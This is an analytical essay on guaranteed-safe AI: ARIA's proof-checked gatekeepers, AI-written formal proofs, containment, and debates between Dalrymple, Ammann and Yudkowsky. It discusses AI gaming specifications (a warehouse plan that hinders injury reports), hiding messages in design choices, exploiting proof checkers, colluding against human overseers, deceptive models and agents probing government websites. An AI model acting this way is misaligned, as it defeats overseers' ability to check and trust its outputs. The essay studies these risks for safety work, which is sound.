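φ(*s*) and α(*i*) → φ(*u*(*s*, *i*))

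φ(*s*) → γ(*v*(*s*))

The first line means that a safe machine whose input meets the assumption will be safe at the next step. The second means that a safe machine always satisfies its guarantee.

Suppose a battery keeps the grid's frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz, provided that a nearby pumping station never changes its demand by more than 2 megawatts in a minute. The station never changes its demand by more than 1 megawatt in a minute, provided that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Both guarantees hold if the machines start in safe states, even though each depends on the other. Each machine keeps its guarantee now, which gives the other an input that meets its assumption, so both will be safe at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the argument isn't circular. A checker only has to examine each machine separately and confirm that every guarantee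 is at least as strict as the assumption it must meet. For ten machines, it would check about 10,000 states instead of 10 to the power of 30, though it would have to consider the possible inputs for each state.

Capucci and Myers also give a rule for simplification. If a simple model follows a detailed one faithfully at every step, a certificate for the simple model carries over to the detailed one. Engineers who have a detailed model of the battery's chemistry could use this rule to prove that leaving the chemistry out does not invalidate the certificate. They cannot use it to connect the most detailed model to the battery itself, because the battery is not a mathematical object. Somebody has to justify that connection by measurement.

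The paper extends its method to random processes and to systems of differential equations. Capucci and Myers focus on the abstract algebra and leave practical software for later. Their work builds on Libkind and Myers's *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), which sets out a general framework for connecting systems of many kinds, including Petri nets. In a comment on the blog post *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), a mathematician defending the programme wrote that much of it combines existing methods and that the innovation is mostly in "doing all of it at once".

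ARIA also wants a new kind of database for the results. Today's proof tools keep proofs in text files written for people. ARIA's database would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects, and accept a theorem only with a proof that passes the checker. When an agent added a fact, the database would not have to recheck everything else. Each agent could work on its own copy, and if two agents' changes conflicted, the database would report which constraint they broke. This could let thousands of agents build on each other's results without having to trust each other. It would not protect them from a bad assumption, because every theorem derived from a false axiom would still pass the checker.

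The underlying theory has taken longer than planned, and fewer people now work on its central part. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog Azimuth, reported in November that Dalrymple had separated all but a few of the theory teams from the main project and left them free to pursue their own ideas. Myers had been expected to integrate everyone's formalisms, which Baez called a huge job. Instead, Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page account of the whole framework by September 2026.

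In May 2026, ARIA still described a reference definition of its languages as a goal. On 9 September 2026, the programme's public notebook held three posts, which ARIA lists as covering Petri nets, an experimental language whose programs are diagrams, and supply chains. Parts of the theory have come out as separate papers, but the notebook does not yet give toolmakers a single definition to build on. Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, a funding page from a software lab that works on the programme, calls failure to achieve all of its goals "the likely outcome". The lab expects to leave useful open-source components in any case.

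### Proofs written by AI

Work on finding proofs has gone much better. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported results on what he calls vericoding, in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. AI systems succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with an automatic solver that fills in many of the proof steps. Lean, a language for programs and mathematics, usually requires the author to supply more of them. The success rates may therefore depend on how much help each language gives as well as how good the AI is.

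In an easier task, the AI received a finished program and only had to write the proof. Its success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Tegmark's group and the Beneficial AI Foundation are now trying to verify the messaging app Signal.

He gave these figures in November 2025, and people have since used AI on larger projects. The Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described several of them in a talk in June. In one, Ilya Sergey at the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts on blockchains, with a proof of 39,000 lines of Lean. The borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. Anthropic's Claude models repaired broken proofs, applied established patterns to new places and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to supply new strategies himself.

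A team at Google is writing Anneal, a tool for "unsafe" Rust, the parts of a program in which the programmer switches off some of the compiler's protection. According to the Lean FRO, such code accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, and programmers usually explain only in comments why they think it is safe. With Anneal, they write a formal specification beside the code instead. Google's coding agent Antigravity has written unsafe Rust and proved it sound. Anneal cannot analyse some operations, so the programmer states what they do as axioms. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt, and an engineer on the project says his team verifies code "faster than we can write it". The Lean FRO has an interest in presenting Lean's successes and gives no failure rate for any of these projects, so they are less informative than a benchmark about how often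 AI succeeds.

Researchers are also setting AI harder tests. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) cites Vero, a benchmark that tests whether agents can build whole repositories of verified software. Verifying a repository is much harder than verifying a single function because a proof about one part may depend on hundreds of definitions elsewhere. Amazon has already verified commercially important software. AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* describes a proof that the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps different cloud customers' data apart, is correct and secure. AWS credits a proof assistant, a tool that helps people develop proofs, so this is better evidence for formal verification than for AI.

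According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two AI systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for university students, with proofs in Lean. Another system, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about the densest way to pack spheres. It followed a plan that people had prepared for the eight-dimensional case, but worked from the original research paper for the 24-dimensional one.

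Ammann had predicted rapid progress of this kind when she replied to critics. She cited a rise from 26 to 63 per cent in a year on a set of competition problems, and she expected AI to take over much of the labour that made verified software so expensive. Dickson also thought AI would probably help with proofs, but they disagreed about whether it would help model the world.

### From software to power stations

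Software is an unusually favourable case because people designed it to follow exact rules. In slides for his foundation, Tegmark gives a specification for a function that does arithmetic with very large numbers and returns its answer in five parts. The theorem states that each part stays below a fixed limit and that the answer is correct modulo a number *p*, meaning it leaves the right remainder when divided by *p*. Nobody has to measure anything to state this theorem. A person writes the theorem, an AI agent can write the proof, and Lean checks it. Before anyone can state a similar theorem about a power station, an engineer has to measure how quickly a turbine slows down when its steam supply fails, and how much this varies with age.

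Certificates for physical systems are also harder to find than proofs about most software. The method that Žikelić and colleagues used checks a neural network's danger score at a finite number of points. With 100 points for each variable, a system with three variables needs a million checks. A system with ten needs 10^20, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion checks a second. Engineers can reduce the number of checks by dividing the system into parts and combining the parts' certificates, as Capucci and Myers propose, if the parts do not depend on one another too closely. ARIA accepts that an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. It is relying on neural networks that learn certificates, a method that the 2026 results on AI-written software proofs did not test.

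AI can help to write the models too. Ammann suggested assistants that propose parts of a model and look for consequences that would surprise the human experts. She did not want AI to do the whole job, because a mistaken or deceptive assistant could then leave something out, and she wanted people to be able to audit the result. Dickson was sceptical even of this. He argued that human experts have spent millions of hours on existing scientific models, so AI with the abilities of a human expert would not transform the work, even in large numbers. He may underrate how much of the work is routine, as much of the proof work on Move turned out to be.

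Some early evidence suggests that AI can build formal models by itself. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), AI agents explored 25 games and produced models of them, with proofs in Lean. An agent can learn about a game by trying a foolish move, losing and starting again, but the owner of a national grid cannot cause blackouts to find out how often a rare fault leads to one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a grid of a certain design has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure, in total across all grids of that design. They can learn faster by testing individual parts, but they then have to assume they know how the parts will behave together.

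## Does checking an AI's outputs replace aligning it?

Even if engineers could model everything that matters and find every proof they needed, the AI behind the gatekeeper would still have whatever goals its training gave it. Pessimists think those goals are the main danger, and that people cannot safely use the work of a hostile AI much cleverer than they are. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI hope people can use such an AI safely without knowing its goals.

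### What the approach leaves out

Ammann (2025) wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that guaranteed-safe AI is not meant to solve "ambitious (intent) alignment or agent foundations". Ambitious alignment means giving a powerful AI goals so good that people could safely let it act on them. Ammann instead proposes keeping the AI in a high-security container and getting useful work out of it without trying to guide or change its goals. She notes that this is similar to AI control, a line of research that also aims to use untrusted AI safely.

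She describes this as safety engineering for "ASL-4" systems, a term from Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. When Dalrymple and colleagues described the scale in 2024, level 1 meant no meaningful risk of catastrophe, and levels 4 and above generally meant human or superhuman intelligence.

Ammann's range starts above AI that could greatly help somebody cause large-scale harm. An AI within the range might manipulate anyone who talks to it, copy itself out of its developer's computers or improve itself without help. The range ends below AI that could discover new physical principles purely by computation and exploit them. The range needs an upper limit like this because the container and the world model both rely on known physics. An AI that knew a physical law unknown to the people containing it could do things that their model rules out.

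Some of the AIs Yudkowsky worries about fall below the ceiling. His usual example of a lethal AI builds microscopic machines, which he thinks known physics allows. He and Ammann disagree about whether anyone could use such an AI safely without aligning it.

### Too weak to matter or too clever to check

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 against using a dangerous AI only for safe jobs. A sponge does nothing dangerous, he writes in MIRI's copy of *AGI Ruin*, but it also does not stop another company from building an AI that kills everyone six months later. The AI's job has to be big enough to prevent that, and he thinks no weak AI could do it. People cannot do it by themselves because their opponents are about as capable as they are, so they would need an AI that could work out things they could not.

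His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required and does not recommend it.

Yudkowsky also thinks an AI with that much power would produce plans that nobody could check. If people could not have made a plan themselves, it probably depends on something they do not know, so they cannot work out all its effects. He compares this with showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on laws of nature that nobody then knew. If he is right, people can check only outputs that are too weak to save the world.

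Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to greater safety, without the need for one great act, because people could use the same method to make one application after another. Secure power grids and computer networks, for example, would leave hostile people and hostile AI with fewer ways to cause havoc.

Dalrymple gives a more ambitious example in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview. A superintelligent AI would design and manage factories that make masks and other protection against disease. The people checking a factory would only have to verify that it made masks and could not make drones, without having to decide whether a genetic sequence was a virus.

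Such measures could stop many attacks, but a set of narrow defences covers only the dangers that people have thought of, and Yudkowsky worries that a superintelligence will think of others. Gatekeepers are also poorly suited to tasks like the one in his GPU example. He says the machines that hunted down the chips would have to work in an extremely complicated open environment. A model loose enough to cover that environment would probably be too loose for anyone to prove anything useful with it. Narrow uses would be enough if every developer kept its dangerous AI behind a gatekeeper, but proofs can't make developers do that, so it depends on politics.

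### What people still have to understand

Advocates such as Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about checking more directly, writing that people need to understand only the short program that checks the proof, not the proof itself or the AI's system.

Suppose an AI designs a bridge and supplies a ten-million-line proof that the bridge will carry 40-tonne lorries in winds of up to 150 kilometres an hour. A verifier can check the proof, so the owners do not have to read it or know how the AI thought of the design. They still have to know exactly what the proof shows. If "carry" means only that the bridge will not collapse, it might still sway so much that drivers lose control. The owners also have to know whether the wind ever blows harder than 150 kilometres an hour. If they understand the verifier's code, they can know that the theorem is true in the model, but not whether it covers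 what they need the bridge to do.

In the interview, Dalrymple says that people must be able to audit the specification reliably. He expects the best solutions to very large problems, and the proofs about them, to be incomprehensibly complex. But he thinks the basic assumptions of those proofs would be scientific theories that people could just about understand. A GPU, for example, has billions of parts, but the physical laws behind it are short. He imagines many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, using AI assistance to audit a formal version of scientific knowledge, though no single person would understand all of it.

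This partly answers the air-conditioner example. Suppose a thirteenth-century engineer has a proof checker and a formal model of everything known in his time. The model doesn't include the fact that gases cool as they expand, so nobody can prove that the machine will cool a room. He may also want a proof that it is harmless. If his model allows an unfamiliar fluid to do anything, no such proof exists, and he has to do without the machine. If the model treats only listed substances as poisonous and the coolant isn't listed, the proof succeeds even though a leak could kill him.

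A checker can therefore let people rely on anything that follows from what they already know, however long the chain of reasoning. But if a plan relies on a new fact about the world, somebody has to add that fact to the model, and people must either test it themselves or take the AI's word for it. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger if a world-saving plan would need new facts than if it would need only very long deductions from known ones. The microscopic machines in his example might need mostly deduction, if he is right that known physics allows them.

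### Writing down "no harm"

Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot to show how hard it can be to write a specification. Suppose its designers want a guarantee that it never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the verifier would need a very detailed model of the world. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

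Designers can use a proxy that is easier to measure than harm and usually goes along with it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may stop working once somebody optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Suppose an AI plans the work in a warehouse as cheaply as possible, and its specification allows at most one reported injury a year. Of the plans that meet this limit, 999 in 1,000 prevent accidents, and one makes accidents very hard to report. A manager who picked a plan at random would almost certainly get a good one. The AI compares them all, and if hindering reports is cheaper than preventing accidents, it picks the bad plan every time. The verifier correctly confirms that reported injuries stay within the limit. The problem remains even though the AI can fully meet the limit, because it picks the cheapest plan that does.

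To align an AI, people have to work out what it should aim at and then get a trained system to aim at it. A gatekeeper could make the second job unnecessary, because an AI with the wrong goal would still have to offer plans that pass the check. That would be very valuable, since nobody knows how to reliably give a neural network a chosen goal. But people would still have to do the first job, at least for the values the specification has to protect.

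The highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications would require a full account of human values, which Yudkowsky considers far too complicated to get right on the first attempt. Corrigibility looks like a more modest goal, and their paper cites MIRI's own work on it among attempts to define properties that make an AI safer. But Yudkowsky reports that MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down. A verifier can't check an AI for corrigibility without such a formula.

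AI could learn the specification from human behaviour, but behaviour usually fits several explanations. A man who always carries an umbrella when rain is forecast may hate getting wet, or he may only be protecting an expensive suit. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, most kinds of data would not show which explanation is right, even in unlimited amounts. They add that what the AI learns is usually hard for people to interpret, so an audit might miss a mistake.

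Another proposal treats a person and an AI as players in a game. They share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Engineers could prove things about the AI's behaviour within this game, but any proof would depend on assumptions about how people's actions reveal what they want.

### Limits for one job at a time

Advocates reply that most gatekeepers do not need a general definition of harm. Ammann would specify which states a particular system may enter, without specifying the rest of human values. Omohundro argues that if people can choose precise but coarse safety criteria, gatekeepers between the AI and the machinery it controls can enforce them.

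A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can require that a car not hit pedestrians, even though nobody can write an exact formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

Ammann's most useful suggestion is to check whether the system can still recover, instead of whether everything the AI does is good. The AI may act only while a simple, trusted backup could still bring the system to safety.

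Suppose an AI is driving an automatic shuttle towards a closed barrier at 20 metres per second. The backup can slow the shuttle by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop it. The AI makes a new decision every second and can at worst speed the shuttle up by 2 metres per second before the next one. The shuttle would then travel 21 metres and reach 22 metres per second, and the backup would need 48.4 metres to stop it. The gatekeeper can therefore allow the AI another second if the barrier is 70 metres away, because 49 metres would remain, but at 69 metres the backup has to brake, because only 48 would remain.

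The gatekeeper checks only a moment ahead and doesn't need a definition of good driving. But somebody has to know which states are unsafe, and there has to be a way back from every other state. Many physical machines have one, but there is usually no way back once an AI has persuaded somebody of something or people have published a dangerous design.

Designers could also use other AI systems to find gaps in a specification. These systems could invent cases that one draft specification allows and another forbids, or show the designers a surprising plan that meets the current draft. If the warehouse's designers saw the plan that hinders accident reports, they would realise at once that they had to change the limit.

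Yudkowsky distrusts schemes in which one AI checks another, because he expects sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate against people. His argument applies to an assistant that is supposed to report gaps, since it could conceal one, but not to a verifier that is a short program with no goals. Ammann would use narrow AI for the assistant's work. A narrow assistant is less likely to conspire, but it may miss a gap that the far more capable AI behind the gatekeeper would find.

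She also defends written specifications in the way that advocates defend written world models, arguing that other methods face the same gap and that outsiders can at least see what the designers chose. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible".

### Testing a specification

Programmers face a smaller version of the same problem. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes research on turning what a user wants from a program into statements a computer can check. Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, thinks AI has made this research urgent because it writes code faster than people can review it.

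His first example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants both 2s removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. An AI could write a program for either version and prove it correct, but only the user knows which version is right.

Experts also miss gaps in specifications. In one study that Lahiri describes, GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returned an empty result would satisfy it. The specification should also have required the result to include every common element.

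An automated test found the mistake. The test starts with examples of correct answers and alters some to make them wrong. A good specification accepts the correct answers and rejects the altered ones. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3. GPT-4's specification correctly rejects 2, 3, 5 but wrongly accepts 2 alone. Across the evaluation, the tests found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent.

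Another system, TiCoder, asks the user about cases where candidate programs give different results. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they correctly evaluated from 40 to 84 per cent.

These results are good, but researchers have mostly tested small, self-contained programs. Lahiri lists programs with side effects, or with several processes running at once, among the problems still to solve. Safety specifications would be harder to test for two reasons. First, Lahiri wants the altered answers to resemble natural mistakes, whereas a hostile AI would look for gaps in the specification that nobody would find by accident. Second, a user can easily tell whether a number belongs in a list, but may not be able to tell whether a plan for the national grid would hurt anyone. Asking people to judge examples then runs into Yudkowsky's original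 objection.

### Containing the AI and still using it

Even with a good specification, people have to keep the AI contained while it works, which Dalrymple expects to be the easier part. In the interview, he estimates that people could build containers that a superintelligence could not escape for at least another 20 or 30 years, after which new physics might become a worry. He expects AI companies to improve their security anyway because they fear spies, though he admits nobody can yet reach the highest level on the scale he uses.

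Yudkowsky thinks containment can work only on relatively weak AI, because the human operators are not secure. Dalrymple largely agrees about that danger, and expects a conversation with a hostile superintelligence to end badly however strong its container. He wants people instead to give it formally stated problems and receive only verified solutions.

Alfonseca and colleagues have used the theory of computation to argue that nobody could ever verify a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, discusses their paper. They argue that any harmless program can be put inside a new one that runs it and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the original one finishes. A method that could always tell whether a program would do harm could therefore always tell whether a program would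 finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can always tell whether a program will finish.

CSER replies that a similar argument seems to apply to programs in general, not just superintelligent ones. The argument also has little force against a gatekeeper, which does not have to judge every program correctly. It can reject any program that comes without a proof, including some that are safe.

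### One best answer

If many outputs meet the specification, the AI can choose among them for its own reasons. Suppose a mask design has 1,000 small dimensions, each of which could take any of 16 values without affecting how well the mask works. Each choice carries 4 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the whole design could carry 4,000 bits. That is enough to encode an unrequested message of 500 characters.

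To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information.

Tie-breaking rules can turn an ordinary task into one with a single answer. Suppose a grid needs 100 megawatts at the lowest cost. Stations A and B each supply 60 megawatts for £6,000 an hour, and stations C and D each supply 40 megawatts for £4,000. Of the 16 possible combinations, four tie for the lowest cost.

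| Stations | Cost per hour | Emissions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | £10,000 | 50 tonnes |
| A and D | £10,000 | 55 tonnes |
| B and C | £10,000 | 50 tonnes |
| B and D | £10,000 | 55 tonnes |

If the operators add that emissions should be as low as possible, two pairs remain. If they also prefer the pair that comes first in alphabetical order, only the pair A and C remains. The alphabetical rule's only practical value is that it takes the last choice away from the AI.

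Over 30 days, an AI that could choose freely among the four pairs each day could send 60 bits, enough to spell 12 letters. If every day's problem has one correct answer, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so it can send at most 30 bits. If the operators also stop using it the first time it declines, it can send just under 5 bits over the whole month, because there are only 31 possible histories, one for each day on which it might first decline and one in which it never does.

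Yudkowsky argues that a powerful enough AI could gain overwhelming power through "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". Five bits a month is a very narrow channel, so the proposal would remove a condition his argument depends on. The five-bit limit holds only if people never see the proof or anything else the AI writes, because those could carry messages too.

Dalrymple describes the same method for a mask. The AI would have to meet requirements for cost, weight and efficiency, then find the smoothest shape, then the one with the most even curvature, and so on through about 50 ranked criteria. Many of these criteria would not matter to people, but together they would leave the AI no room to hide a message in the design.

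Alphabetical order can make an answer unique by settling any tie between designs that people can write down, but proving that the answer is the best is much harder. A checker can compare all 16 combinations of four stations, but 100 stations have about 10^30 combinations, and comparing a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. The AI would have to find a shorter proof that no other combination is better, and computer scientists suspect that for many problems of this type, no short proof exists in the hardest cases.

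Requiring a unique answer removes the AI's freedom to choose, but the answer can still be bad if the designers made a mistake in the specification. If the warehouse specification still counts only reported injuries, the cheapest plan may be the one that makes injuries harder to report, and even an AI that wished the workers well could only give that plan or decline. The designers must also write the tie-breaking rules themselves, because an AI that helped write them could influence which answer was chosen.

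Dalrymple argues that an AI limited in this way can do no harm, because it can only give the right answer or decline. That claim is too strong if people depend on the AI. A grid controller that declines during an emergency could cause a blackout unless the operators have a backup.

If nobody can prove that an answer is unique, Ammann would limit how much information the AI's choice can carry. A choice among 1,000 equally good designs can carry about 10 bits. In another online discussion, an advocate suggested training the AI to prefer simple designs and to choose evenly among equally simple ones. A critic replied that an AI might also manipulate people by what it leaves out, and that penalising complexity would remove helpful surprises along with harmful ones. He did not think such training should be called a guarantee.

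A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* interpreted Ammann's limit as assuming that a person is safe from manipulation as long as the AI has sent fewer than some number of bits. Nobody knows this number, and it probably depends on timing, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 spread over a year. The approach therefore still needs some theory of human psychology, although it is much easier to believe that a few bits cannot take over a person's mind than that a long conversation cannot. The limit also covers only messages, so engineers would have to verify separately that nothing the AI designs can harm people physically.

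### How much work would fit

The commenter who had asked Ammann for a model of human psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work such an AI could do if people could use it only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers.

Dalrymple guessed in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that such tasks generate between 5 and 12 per cent of GDP, provided people had enough time to write the specifications. He called this a lot, but far less than people could gain from unrestricted AI. He did not explain how he reached the figure, so it is better evidence of what the plan's designer expects than of what the plan would achieve.

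If he meant the world economy, the range would be very roughly $5 trillion to $14 trillion a year. A company could earn a great deal from that work and still lose to a competitor that accepted no such limit. The estimate is also based on what the tasks are worth today, but a superintelligence might do some far better or make other tasks worth doing for the first time.

Which tasks are in the share matters more to the pessimists than how large it is. Planning a power grid could qualify, because people can say exactly what makes one plan better than another. Proving a mathematical theorem could also qualify, if any valid proof will do and people learn only whether one exists. One commenter on Ammann's post suggested that AI mathematicians could help with alignment research that is already mostly mathematical, such as Kosoy's.

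But someone would have to define success precisely enough for a program to check before anyone could ask the AI behind the gatekeeper how to align a superintelligence and accept only a proven answer. MIRI's researchers could not write such a definition even for an AI whose only goal was to make diamond.

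## Would it be adopted in time, and does its founder still think it is needed?

A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so Dalrymple's original plan also had a political part. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he says all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that researchers would develop a safe way to use AI, and that international coordination would then get everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous to follow it, or something equivalent. He no longer thinks such coordination is politically possible, and he now thinks the danger is much smaller than he once believed.

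### Two kinds of agreement

The worldwide halt that MIRI wants also needs an agreement, and one large country that refused could ruin a halt as easily as it could ruin a rule about gatekeepers.

A halt would probably be easier to inspect than a gatekeeper rule. Inspectors would have to find the large data centres and make sure nobody was training a more powerful model in them. Under a gatekeeper rule, powerful models would already exist, and inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody ran one outside its container. Since a model is a file, a single stolen copy could defeat the rule. But countries that used gatekeepers would keep some of the benefits of powerful AI, so they would have less to gain by cheating. Governments could begin a halt tomorrow, but they can't require gatekeepers yet because the method is unfinished.

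The two proposals could also work together, since a halt could provide time to build gatekeepers. Dalrymple comes close to suggesting this in the interview. He gives "you just don't build it" as the extreme form of a good safety case, and when the interviewer asks what a pause would be for, he describes a boxed AI that answers only questions with a single correct answer.

### Five years or sixty

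The length of a halt would depend on how long gatekeepers took to build. Dalrymple recalls saying in 2022 that his Open Agency Architecture would take 5 to 10 years, which meant finishing between 2027 and 2032. Many people thought this was absurdly short. Dalrymple says Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, called the idea hopeless and estimated 30 to 60 years, which would mean finishing between 2052 and 2082.

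By 2026 Dalrymple thought even the short estimate was too long. He says in the interview that to stop anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence, the method "would need to have been ready now". He also says that AI capable of transforming the world on a catastrophic scale is still at least a year away. The two remarks are consistent if governments need time to negotiate and companies need time to rebuild their systems.

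Nobody has yet shown which forecast was better. Dalrymple says the theory is on course to produce useful tools by the end of 2027, the early end of his range. But those tools are for modelling systems such as supply chains and aircraft. There is a large gap between them and a gatekeeper for a superhuman AI, and ARIA has cancelled most of the work that would have shown how large.

If Leahy is right, a halt that waited for gatekeepers would have to outlast several changes of government in every country that signed. If Dalrymple could set policy for a better-coordinated humanity, he would choose a shorter pause of about 12 years and bring the risk down to about 2 per cent. He would spend those years on "prosaic alignment", which means improving the training methods that companies already use.

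### Why Dalrymple stopped expecting an agreement

Dalrymple strongly favoured international governance when he spoke at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. By January 2026 he saw little hope in it. He discusses the reasons with Vals, a pseudonymous board member of the French Centre for AI Safety, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*. Governments had lost much of their interest in AI safety and in cooperating with one another. Models that anyone can download were becoming more capable, and China was making progress towards its own supply of advanced chips.

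In the later interview, Dalrymple puts most weight on chips. Makers of the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Reuters had reported at the end of 2025 that China was making an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to do without them. Dalrymple argues that this effort ruins the case for slowing down together even if it fails, because China's leaders have good enough reason to believe it will work. A country that expects to make its own chips has less reason to accept limits, and other countries cannot enforce limits by refusing to sell to it.

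He also thinks the perceived risk from AI has been falling since about 2024, and some companies and governments would now rather race than have everyone slow down. If everyone believed that AI carried a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, he says, agreeing not to build it would be very easy.

ARIA's 2024 model of a race leads to the same conclusion. In the model, mainstream AI is always the better choice for a developer who puts the chance of an accident below about 34 per cent. Dalrymple now puts the chance of AI-caused extinction below 5 per cent. An accident in the model is not quite the same as extinction, but a developer who shared his optimism would have no selfish reason to choose the safe design. His change of mind therefore weakens the incentive his own programme relied on.

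Events in September 2026 only partly supported him. Public fear was not fading. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon helped set off a panic when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or far higher. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Letting in evaluators was the only one of the three steps that either company promised to take on its own. OpenAI did, however, pause the training of its latest models later that month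 after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.

The American government refused to slow down. President Trump vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a continuing dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. Reuters reported that the two sides had reached a consensus on such a dialogue. The United States had also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, which does not limit what either country builds.

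This fits a narrower forecast that Dalrymple makes in the interview. He thinks the United States and China won't be able to agree to slow frontier AI development, but could still agree to restrict misuse while they continue to race. For example, they could stop releasing their most advanced models for anyone to download and offer them only through services that block dangerous requests.

A pessimist can reply that a halt would have to begin with public alarm and a channel between the two powers. Dalrymple allows that "a big warning shot" could revive the idea, though he thinks one unlikely. But an agreement that began this way would probably be about pace or access. Neither Amodei's three steps nor the dialogue requires anyone to use a mathematical guarantee.

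### From 70 per cent to under 5

Dalrymple says he put the risk at between 70 and 80 per cent in 2022. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In the later interview he puts it at less than 5 per cent. When he talked to Vals, he still called the January figure unacceptable.

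His old fear came largely from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, yet beat an earlier version that had learned from huge numbers of human games. This suggested to him that an AI could become extremely good at strategy, or at destruction, without picking up any human values.

Language models start from human writing instead. Dalrymple believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 they went from merely imitating people's moral judgements to grasping what those judgements are about. He calls what they grasped the "natural abstraction" of good, meaning a concept that different minds would reach independently because it fits something real. He compares it to the quadratic equation, which both Babylonian and Chinese mathematicians found.

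He cites experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it also began to praise Hitler when asked about its favourite politician. Dalrymple concludes that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training that rewards any real virtue should move the whole model towards good. The experiments show that one kind of bad behaviour can spread to others. They are weaker evidence that good behaviour spreads as reliably, or that it would survive in a system much cleverer than its trainers.

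Dalrymple expects models that reflect on themselves and help to train their successors to move closer to goodness, though he doesn't claim that today's models are reliably good. He compares them to a ball on the slope of a basin, which is not yet at the bottom but will roll there if nobody interferes. He told Vals that this is now a reason to favour faster self-improvement. MIRI spent years studying whether an agent's goals would survive repeated changes to itself, and Dalrymple thinks they would improve.

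Dalrymple blames most of the remaining deception on training that rewards a model for passing automatic tests, because some ways of passing are dishonest. He calls OpenAI's o3, which he thinks had too much of this training, "a pathological liar". In November 2025 he hoped that companies would train models on ARIA's proof-checking tools, but he now urges them to give up training on automatic tests in general. He makes a partial exception for strict proof checking, which he thinks might be safe at present levels of ability, but he expects more capable systems to exploit the checker or prove a theorem subtly different from the intended one.

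He breaks his remaining 5 per cent into five dangers of about one point each:

- He may be wrong that minds converge on wisdom.
- Solar farms may crowd out the land that people need for food.
- Somebody may use AI to make an exceptionally bad disease.
- A country may launch a military first strike because it wrongly trusts its AI weapons.
- Two strong but violent coalitions of AIs may go to war.

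Most pessimists would object first to his assigning only one percentage point to the risk that he is wrong about wisdom. If there is a 30 per cent chance that he is wrong, and a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if he is, that risk alone contributes 15 percentage points.

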